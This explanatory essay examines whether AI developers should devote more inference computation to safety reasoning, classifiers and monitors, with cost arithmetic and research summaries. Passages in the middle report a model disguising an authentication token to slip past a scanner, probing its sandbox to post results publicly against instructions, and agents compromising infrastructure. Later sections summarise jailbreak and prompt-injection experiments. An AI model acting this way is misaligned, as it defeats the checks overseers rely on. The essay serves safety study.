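# Spending More Computation on Safety as AI Systems Grow More Capable

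## What does it mean to spend computation on safety?

Safety reasoning is the computation an AI system does during use to judge whether a request, answer or action is safe. For example, a chatbot may generate several paragraphs of hidden text before it replies to a worrying question, and a second model may check that reply before the user sees it. Whether developers should spend more computation on this as their systems grow more capable is an open question in AI safety. The answer depends on how language models work and what they cost to run.

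### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one it runs a pass through its network that takes into account the request and everything it has written so far. Researchers call this process inference, to distinguish it from training, in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the network's internal numbers. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses during inference.

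A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's customers do not see the raw chain, but they pay for it at the same rate as the visible answer. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, the chain is usually a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, depending on the problem. Programmers can also set the model's reasoning effort on a scale from "none" to "max", although some models offer only part of the scale.

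Every token needs its own pass through the network, so a chain that is twice as long costs about twice as much. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $50 per million tokens written, according to the company's *Pricing* list from September 2026. At that rate, a 300-token answer (about 225 words) costs 3 cents including a 300-token chain, or about 46 cents including a 9,000-token chain. Reading costs less, at $10 per million tokens, because a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel. This keeps down the cost of safety checks, many of which involve reading a lot of text and writing only a short verdict.

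### Why inference matters to a developer's costs

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use of the model. If training costs $100 million, that comes to 10 cents per answer if the model gives a billion answers, and one cent if it gives ten billion. But the developer pays for inference again with every answer. An answer that needs 2 cents of computation costs 2 cents however many people ask, and about 60 cents if the chain of thought becomes 30 times as long.

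The factor of 30 comes from *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), in which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined why reasoning models do so much better than the models they were built from. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built from, using the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems called MATH. At equal output length, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher. It could also make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. Longer thinking therefore accounted for 82% of the total gain. On tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, it accounted for 63% and 92%.

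Ord also found that scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens was multiplied by a given factor. If using 30 times the tokens adds 28 points, each doubling adds a little under 6. The first doubling may take a few hundred extra tokens and the last one many thousands, for the same improvement. Ord's tests measured skill at mathematics and science, so they do not show that safety improves at the same rate, but they illustrate how the computation needed for each further gain grows when a developer has a model think longer about every request.

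The size of that bill relative to training varies by company. Ord wrote that major AI companies were already starting to spend more on serving customers than on training, but Anthropic's accounts do not fit that description. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a similar pattern for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in that period, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers, though that could still be close to $3 billion. Part of the research bill is also for inference, because in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) a model writes out many attempts at each task.

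The cost of any particular ability also tends to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that reaching a fixed level of performance becomes roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. For example, scoring about 27% on a difficult mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. If the trend carries over to safety work, a check that is too expensive to run on every request today may be affordable in a year or two. By then, though, the developer's newest model will be doing harder tasks, and the old check may no longer be enough.

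### Where safety reasoning happens

One place to spend computation on safety is inside the model that answers the user. Before it replies, a reasoning model can use part of its chain of thought to consider what the user probably wants, what the developer's rules allow and what harm an answer could do. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies for this purpose. This approach needs no extra system, but each token of this thinking costs as much as any other token the main model generates.

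Developers can also put a separate checker between the model and the user. The traditional checker is a safety classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so a developer who changes the rules has to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a checker that takes a written policy and the content as input, then reasons in a chain of thought before giving a verdict. A developer can change this checker's behaviour by editing the policy.

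Reasoning of this kind is slow and takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI does not apply its internal version to everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag any content that might be relevant. They catch nearly all the relevant content but raise many false alarms, and the reasoning checker then reviews what they flag. This is a cascade, in which a check that uses little computation runs on everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Sometimes OpenAI sends the answer while the reasoning checker is still running, and intervenes afterwards if the checker finds a problem.

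Some monitors follow AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's actions may be dangerous in sequence even if each one looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such monitor. Simple detectors check the agent's internal activity at every token it writes. If a detector flags something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole course of the task. For the most serious alerts, the system pages human staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI uses this system for training runs and evaluations, as well as for some everyday use of its strongest models.

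Computation for safety research is separate from the kinds above, though budgets often combine them. Researchers use it to train experimental models, test new methods and look for flaws before a release. What they learn can improve every later system, and the amount of computation needed does not rise with the number of users. Safety reasoning, by contrast, protects one request or task at a time and takes more computation as use grows. A company that promises a certain percentage of its computers "for safety" could keep the promise with either, but the public would get quite different things. In the same post, OpenAI gives a compute figure for monitoring but none for alignment research, its term for work on making AI systems behave as intended.

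### Two kinds of error

A system that judges requests can make two kinds of error. Harmful compliance is helping with something harmful, and over-refusal is refusing something harmless. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or manipulated requests that the model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

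| System | Harmful requests answered | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 900 of 900 | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0 of 900 | 0% |
| Judges each request | 5 of 100 | 5% | 27 of 900 | 3% |

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so an experiment that reports only this rate cannot show whether extra reasoning has made a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse both.

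The share of requests that are harmful also matters, and in ordinary use it is probably much lower than one in ten. If 1,000 in a million requests were harmful, the system in the bottom row would answer 50 of them and refuse about 30,000 harmless ones. A developer in that position might well use its next unit of computation to recheck refusals.

Measuring either rate also requires deciding which requests are harmful, and people often disagree about that. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* when testing OpenAI's early reasoning models against attacks. In some tests the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a sum, so anyone could check whether the attack had worked. In others the attacker wanted help with misconduct, such as plagiarising academic work, and human judges often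 could not agree whether an answer gave general information or enough detail to really help a wrongdoer.

### Overhead and share

Two ratios describe how much a developer spends on safety reasoning. Overhead is safety compute divided by the compute of the work being checked. Share is safety compute divided by all compute, including the safety compute. If *S* is the safety compute and *W* is the work, overhead is *S*/*W* and share is *S*/(*S* + *W*). Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by *W* gives the conversion:

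share = overhead / (1 + overhead)

An overhead of 20% is a 16.7% share of total computation. When checking uses as much computation as the work itself, the overhead is 100% and the share is 50%. The two measures are nearly equal for small amounts, but the gap between them grows as spending rises, because overhead has no upper limit while the share always stays below 100%.

Figures for safety compute also differ in what work they cover. OpenAI has disclosed a monitoring overhead of roughly 20% and, for some earlier launches, a safety share as high as 16%. The overhead converts to a share of about 17%, but it applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, while the safety share is a fraction of total compute. If a company monitored half of its inference at an overhead of 20%, its overhead across all inference would be 10%.

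Spending on safety can also rise without checking becoming more careful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, another reply to Ord, separates a model that uses more computation on the same task from one that uses more because the task is bigger. The same distinction applies to monitors. When an agent's tasks become ten times as long, the monitor has ten times as much to read, so total safety computation grows while the overhead stays the same. Overhead rises only when the developer checks each piece of work more thoroughly.

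### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "Get me into my late father's email account. I need his insurance papers." The agent can use a web browser and has access to the father's old laptop. The user may be a grieving son or daughter, or a thief who made up the story.

Without safety reasoning, the model can rely on little except what the request resembles. The request looks like account theft, so the model may refuse, or it may simply start looking for a way into the account. A couple of hundred tokens of reasoning are enough to separate the aim, finding the papers, from the means. A few hundred more let the model assess how much each possible answer would help a thief. It settles on contacting the insurer and using the email provider's procedure for the accounts of people who have died, a plan that helps an heir and gives a thief very little. Suppose the model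 has used 600 tokens by this point. More reasoning would add little, because the decision depends on whether the user is telling the truth, and the text doesn't show that.

A small classifier now checks the draft reply, detects that it concerns access to someone else's account, and passes the case to the reasoning checker. This checker reads the request, the draft and a written policy that allows official recovery routes and forbids ways around a login. The draft's last line suggests guessing the answer to the father's security question, so the checker blocks that line and lets the rest through. It uses 1,400 tokens in total to read and reason.

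The agent reads on the provider's page that the procedure requires a death certificate and takes several weeks. It then opens the saved passwords in the laptop's browser and copies one. None of this appears in a message to the user, so a checker that read only requests and answers would have missed it. The monitor's lightweight detector flags the access to the password store, and a stronger model reviews the full history of the task, because the last step alone doesn't show whether the user gave permission. The history shows that the user agreed only to the official route, so the model stops the agent before it logs in. This review uses another 2,000 tokens.

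If the agent's own work took 20,000 tokens and every token took the same amount of computation, the 4,000 tokens of safety reasoning would be an overhead of 20%, or a 16.7% share of the total. The 600 tokens inside the model would be hard to count, since reasoning about safety and about the task is mixed in one chain of thought. A developer that counted only its monitor's tokens would report an overhead of 10% for the same task.

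## Why might safety need more computation as systems improve?

The argument for spending more on safety reasoning as AI systems improve has five premises, which different writers defend in different combinations:

1. Stakes: a more capable system can do more harm with a single action.
2. Difficulty: longer and subtler work takes more reasoning to judge.
3. Volume: AI systems produce more work than people can review.
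4. Attackers: people who want to misuse AI gain computation too.
5. Returns: safety methods that improve with computation can keep up with all this.

The premises about stakes, difficulty, volume and attackers are reasons to expect the need for checking to grow. The premise about returns matters just as much, because a developer that can't make its systems safer by using more computation has to restrict them or build them more slowly.

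### Higher stakes

A chatbot that gives a bad answer leaves a person to act on it, while an agent with access to a company's servers can do the damage itself. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the importance of its task. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August, because it had found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement from Astra's training runs and evaluations to all use of the model with tools.

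Most actions carry much less risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are individual actions by customers' agents running on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call without seeing the rest of the task. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering accounted for almost half the calls. Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries.

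If a small fraction of actions carries most of the danger, a developer can check those actions thoroughly without using much more computation overall. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) calculates that using 100 times as much computation on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the total, while doing the same for 1% of actions would roughly double it. Rising stakes therefore increase the computation needed more if they spread to more actions than if a few actions become more dangerous. The calculation depends on the developer being able to tell in advance which actions are critical, and Gooen accepts that this would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks.

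### Longer and subtler work

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could two years ago. The research organisation METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

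OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model working on a long task can get past a check that examines one action at a time. OpenAI gave an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, a problem that other systems had already solved. After finding that their solutions were private, the model tried to get them from the system that graded submissions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a case can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the whole sequence.

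In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its contest results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. A more persistent model makes more attempts, and a monitor has to judge all of them.

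OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This supports the claim that monitors need to see more of the work when tasks are longer. It is weaker evidence that monitors need to reason more deeply, because the model had written in its chain of thought and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. A simple monitor could have caught it by reading those comments.

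The amount of extra computation depends on how often the monitor rereads earlier steps. If it reads each finished task once, the reading grows only in proportion to the task's length. But a monitor meant to stop an agent in time has to judge the history as it grows. If it rereads everything after each step, a 10-step task requires it to read 55 steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 10), and a 100-step task requires 5,050, about 92 times as much for a task ten times as long. Developers can avoid much of this rereading by storing the monitor's earlier computation, or by running the full review only when a detector that uses little computation raises an alarm.

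Real tasks also tend to be shorter than benchmark results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. In Anthropic's data, its coding agent worked without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches had grown quickly, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The difficulty premise is therefore strongest for a small but growing group of long tasks.

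### More work than people can review

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and several agents can run at once. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not establish that research output has tripled.

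The number is more useful as a measure of how much work there is to review. A researcher who did nothing but watch agents would have to follow about three at a time. OpenAI reports that by June, its staff at the 99th percentile of usage regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day, or more than seven and a half hours per hour of an eight-hour workday. Running time may overstate how much there is to read, since agents can spend some of it waiting for programs to finish.

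People have responded by checking less of the work step by step. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. New users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying attention. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human review covers a shrinking part of the work, and other AI systems are the obvious candidates to check the rest.

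### Attackers with more computation

Attackers can use AI to generate and test new ways around a model's rules, so cheaper computation helps them as well as developers. But so far, some defences have improved faster than the attacks on them. According to the UK government, AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. The figure measures how long expert testers took, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from more computation.

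The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), argues that developers should put more effort into detecting attackers, because refusals alone favour the attacker. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's refusals works one time in ten, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 20 times then has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If a monitor instead notices one harmful query in ten, an attacker who needs 20 queries has an 88% chance of being noticed. Detection can also be more sensitive than refusal, because a false alarm takes time to investigate but doesn't deny the user an answer. This makes detection a natural use for extra computation, and Barak suggests that monitoring may eventually need more inference than the work being monitored, which would mean an overhead above 100%.

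### The Sweet Lesson

More computation helps only if safety methods can use it. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and observed that general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly overtaken programs with human knowledge built in. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human ideas about good play. Sutton's lesson is compatible with careful design. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. People invented it, but it contains no rules about language and keeps improving as developers add data and computation.

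*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on an AI safety forum, applies this to safety and concludes that solutions should also improve with computation. A list of banned phrases, for instance, gets no better on a faster computer, while a model that reasons about a written policy might. The essay gives six examples of research that aims for this property:

- Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written safety policy in its chain of thought, so that it can use more inference to reach a better judgement.
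- AI control sets a team that tries to make a model cause harm against a team that designs safeguards. The longer they play, the better researchers can estimate how likely a scheming model is to succeed, for example in smuggling out a copy of itself.
- In debate, AI systems argue against each other, and a longer debate should give more confidence that the process rewards honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would estimate the probability that an action leads to catastrophe, and its estimate should approach the correct one as it gets more computation.
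- Anthropic's interpretability research looks for the patterns inside a network that matter most for reconstructing its activity, then adds less important ones.
- The Alignment Research Center is working on a program that explains a model's behaviour piece by piece within a computation budget, starting with what matters most for safety.

Deliberative alignment and Scientist AI spend the extra computation while a system is in use. The other examples mainly spend it on research, testing or training, so *The Sweet Lesson* supports using more computation for safety generally, not just for safety reasoning.

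The essay adds that if a method approaches some ideal result as computation grows, that result has to be safe. A model might learn crude shortcuts instead of the policy, and more thinking would then only make it apply the shortcuts more thoroughly. A reader's comment under the essay gives an example from training. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a second model that stands in for human judgement. With enough optimisation, the scores keep rising while the answers start to get worse, because the model has learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. A larger scorer reduces this problem.

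A method can also improve with computation, but too slowly to offset the growing harm from each missed attack. Suppose that harm grows tenfold. To keep the expected harm the same, a developer must cut missed attacks to a tenth of their previous number. If each doubling of computation halves the misses, ten times the computation is enough. If each doubling removes only a fifth of them, the developer needs more than ten doublings, or about 1,300 times the computation.

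Nobody has established which of these is closer to the truth for monitors in general. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still listed scaling laws for automated monitors as a goal. These formulas would answer the question. Monitoring also appears to be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested frontier models for AISI before release and found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected. More computation may make up for part of this, but it can't help a monitor use evidence that a model no longer reveals.

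### Three different conclusions

People who accept the argument may mean that safety should get more computation in absolute terms, a constant share of all computation, or a rising share. Suppose a system takes *N* actions, each action uses *w* units of computation on average, and checking it uses *c* units. The work then takes *N* × *w* units and safety takes *N* × *c*, so the overhead is

(*N* × *c*) / (*N* × *w*) = *c* / *w*

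As a system takes more actions, the computation needed for safety grows, but so does the computation needed for the work itself. Growth in the volume of work is therefore not by itself a reason to raise safety's share of the total.

The table shows a hypothetical developer whose overhead starts at 20%. Over a few years, its number of actions grows tenfold and the computation per action triples.

| Computation per check | Total safety compute | Overhead | Share |
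|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 times as much | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Triples | 30 times as much | 20% | 16.7% |
| Grows sixfold | 60 times as much | 40% | 28.6% |

Safety compute rises at least tenfold in every row, even where its share falls by more than half. The conclusion that safety compute will grow in absolute terms therefore rests almost entirely on the premise that the amount of work will grow, as long as checks are useful and the compute needed per check doesn't fall faster than the amount of work grows.

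A constant share requires the computation per check to grow as fast as the computation per action. Longer tasks can cause this growth because they give a monitor more to read. Barak also argues for a constant share, starting from the premise about attackers. He imagines the world's computation divided among attackers, defenders and everyone else. If attackers have 1% and defenders 10%, defenders keep their ten-to-one advantage however much the total grows. He therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction to always go to safety, though he counts research as well as monitoring. He says the safe ratio could change if AI helps one side more than the other. Even at the same ratio, defenders would need 30% if the attackers' share grew to 3%.

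The claim that safety needs a rising share of computation requires the strongest assumptions. Stakes, subtlety or attackers' resources must grow faster than the computation that goes into the work, and the extra checking must still catch enough to justify the computation it uses. Growth in the volume of work can raise the share only for a time. Computation per check rises as AI checkers take over from human reviewers who can't keep up, but it stops rising for this reason once AI checkers do all the reviewing.

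### Why the share might stay flat or fall

Better-aligned models may need less checking. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, another forum essay, argues that safety problems closely tied to capability will become less important as models improve. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

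Whether this justifies fewer checks depends on how quickly the stakes rise. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer but the average harm becomes ten times greater, the expected harm per action is unchanged, so a check that catches a given fraction of that harm is just as valuable as before. Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), agrees that more capable models are better aligned by several measures, but thinks the improvement has been too small given the higher stakes. Developers also need monitoring to find out how well aligned a model is. Pachocki thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves, because there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations.

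Checks may also get cheaper, but the yearly fall in costs that Epoch AI estimated applies to the work being checked too. If both get cheaper at the same rate, checking's share of spending stays the same. That share falls only if checking gets cheaper faster, for example because small classifiers do most of it or because developers reserve expensive reviews for the few actions Gooen describes.

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the required spending may rise and then fall. He measures the safety tax as investment in safety divided by investment in capability. Some problems have a lasting solution, such as using fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others, such as computer security, keep returning as the technology changes. Most technologies have both kinds, so he expects the tax to start low, peak while researchers are still learning how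 to make the technology safe, and then settle at a long-run level that covers the precautions still needed.

For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to threaten humanity's survival, because they would have difficulty building a power base or hiding inside a company that was looking for them. Very advanced systems would arrive after a long period of alignment research, by which time people might know how to build minds that need little supervision. In between, AI could speed up capability research much more than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure.

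This is a rough picture of existential risk, not a forecast from data. It also counts research together with running safeguards, so the total could fall once the research is finished, even if monitoring takes as much computation as before. But if the picture is right, today's developers are still approaching the peak. A constant share that met today's requirement would then be too small when the danger was greatest, and one large enough for the peak would be more than they needed at other times.

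## Does a model become safer when it reasons for longer?

Extra safety reasoning is worth the computation only if it reduces mistakes. The most direct test is to give a model the same requests with shorter and longer reasoning, and compare how often it makes mistakes. Researchers have run several such tests since early 2025, mostly with encouraging results. But a model can reason usefully about safety only if it has learned in training what counts as unsafe.

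### Training a model to reason about safety

Developers have usually taught models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. The judges follow a written policy, but the model never sees it and has to infer the rules from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the policy itself. OpenAI used it on its o-series, the company's first reasoning models. The training has four steps:

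1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives the model requests that raise safety questions, each with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A scoring model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the requests and trains the model to reproduce the remaining chains and answers. Since the policy is no longer in front of it, the model has to learn to recall the rules.
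4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the same scoring model rewards it for following the policy.

Nobody has to write example answers by hand, so OpenAI can generate training data from just a policy and a set of requests.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and then refuses. A model that answered immediately could not have worked through these steps first.

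OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning, or whether more reasoning would have increased it.

### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues tested this by attacking o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much reasoning effort they requested. They did not train the models to resist the attacks, and they instructed the models to watch for attacks only in the image tests. They measured how often attacks succeeded as the model used more computation and, in most tests, as the attacker used more resources.

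| Attack | What the attacker could increase | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt full of examples in which the model obeys the attacker | Length of the prompt | Success fell towards zero on mathematics |
| An AI attacker that learns from its failed attempts | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Success fell on mathematics, but not on requests for harmful help |
| Artificial inputs tuned with access to the model's internal numbers | Number of inputs and rounds of tuning | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough inputs still worked |
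| Instructions hidden in a web page | Number of hidden instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Altered images | Nothing | Success fell, but remained high |

In the mathematics tests, the researchers told the model to ignore any text between two markers, then let the attacker write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. In one chain of thought, the model identified a long series of examples that all ended in 42 and considered following the pattern, but then worked out that the examples were inside the section it had been told to ignore. For any fixed length of attack prompt, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

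The researchers also combined each of 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of answers to approximate the results of an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. These scores improved almost continuously with more reasoning.

Human testers also found o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the next, and 19% to 21% at the top three. The highest level made new attacks harder to find, but gave almost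 no more protection than the two levels below it against attacks that had worked at other levels. Each level had only 20 successful prompts, so small differences between levels may be due to chance.

More reasoning did not always help. In some attacks, the attacker tried to make the model multiply its answer by 7. These attacks succeeded more often at first as the model reasoned for longer, because it had to solve the problem before it could multiply the answer. With still more reasoning, the model stopped following the attacker. Another attack made the model reason less, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could detect this attack by looking for unusually short chains of thought.

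At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of reasoning chains than in chains of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in these long chains. This pattern is compatible with the overall benefit of more reasoning, because attacks can succeed less often on average as effort rises even if the longest chains at each level remain more vulnerable.

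### When the policy is unclear

Reasoning was least useful when the rules were unclear. At every level of reasoning, the AI attacker could get answers to harmful requests within a few attempts, often by removing the harmful purpose. For example, it turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. The information could still help someone with the original plan, but many people need it for good reasons, and OpenAI's policy allowed the model to provide it.

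The researchers compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. A judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably, but can't settle what an ambiguous law should have said. They list four conditions for a safe response:

- The model can separate instructions from other text.
- A policy exists.
- The model knows the policy.
- The model can apply the policy to an unfamiliar case.

Longer reasoning helped with applying the policy. The experiments did not address the other conditions.

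Unclear rules limit how much reasoning can achieve. Suppose a policy gives a clear answer for 90 of 100 disguised requests and leaves the other 10 open. If the model wrongly complies with 30 of the clear requests and also complies with all 10 open ones, the attack success rate is 40%. Enough reasoning might remove all 30 errors, but the rate would still be 10% until someone decided what the policy should be for the other 10. The measured rate can also stay high when the model follows its policy perfectly, if the scoring model counts answers as harmful that the policy permits.

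### Teaching a small model when to think

OpenAI did not publish the details of its reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed an open method, TARS. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The method depends on three design choices.

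One approach is to keep the initial training brief. The model learns from about 3,600 examples of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoning about harmful requests. The examples don't have to be perfectly safe, because they are meant to give the model varied ways of thinking that reinforcement learning can then improve. When the researchers trained for longer at this stage, the model explored less and ended up with a worse balance between the two kinds of error.

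Another choice is to train on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that sound harmful. When trained only on harmful requests, the model quickly learned to earn the reward by refusing everything, and its chains of thought became much shorter.

The remaining choice is to use separate rewards:

- for a harmful request, reward = format × safety
- for a harmless request, reward = format × helpfulness

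The format score is 1 if the model separates its reasoning from its answer correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A moderation tool rates the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 in several categories. If every rating is below 0.1, the safety score is 1. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the highest rating, so an answer whose highest rating is 0.3 for violence would score 0.7. A separate model scores helpfulness, so refusing a harmless request earns little.

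Kim and colleagues trained five versions, with harmful requests making up between 10% and 90% of the mix. A larger share of harmful requests made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers also trained models with the same requests and rewards but no reasoning, and TARS had a better trade-off between attack success and over-refusal than those models. Because they kept the rest of the training as constant as possible, the comparison is good evidence that reasoning helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and does not just make it refuse more.

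Models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse than models trained by reinforcement learning without any reasoning. TARS models also learned to adjust how long they reasoned. They used an average of 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, which are usually easy to judge, and 457 on requests for advice that might need a professional.

### How much of the reasoning is about safety

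A long chain of thought may contain very little about safety. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the chains of thought of a 1.7-billion-parameter model into sentences, labelled each as related to safety or not, and compared cases where the model refused a harmful request with cases where it complied. The table shows the results for attacks at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity of attack | Average chain, in tokens | Safety-related share when the model refused | Safety-related share when it complied | Attack success rate |
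|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model wrote about three times as much in response to the most complex attacks as to the simplest, yet the most complex attacks succeeded more than six times as often. Much of the extra text was about the task itself, such as a piece of code, a cipher or a logic puzzle. At every level of complexity, the share of text about safety was at least twice as high when the model refused as when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the safety reasoning caused the refusals, since that reasoning may explain a refusal that was already determined.

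Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for complex attacks to need more safety reasoning. They represent a request as the average of one harmful idea, *c*₀, and *k* harmless ones:

*x* = (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + ... + *c*ₖ) / (*k* + 1)

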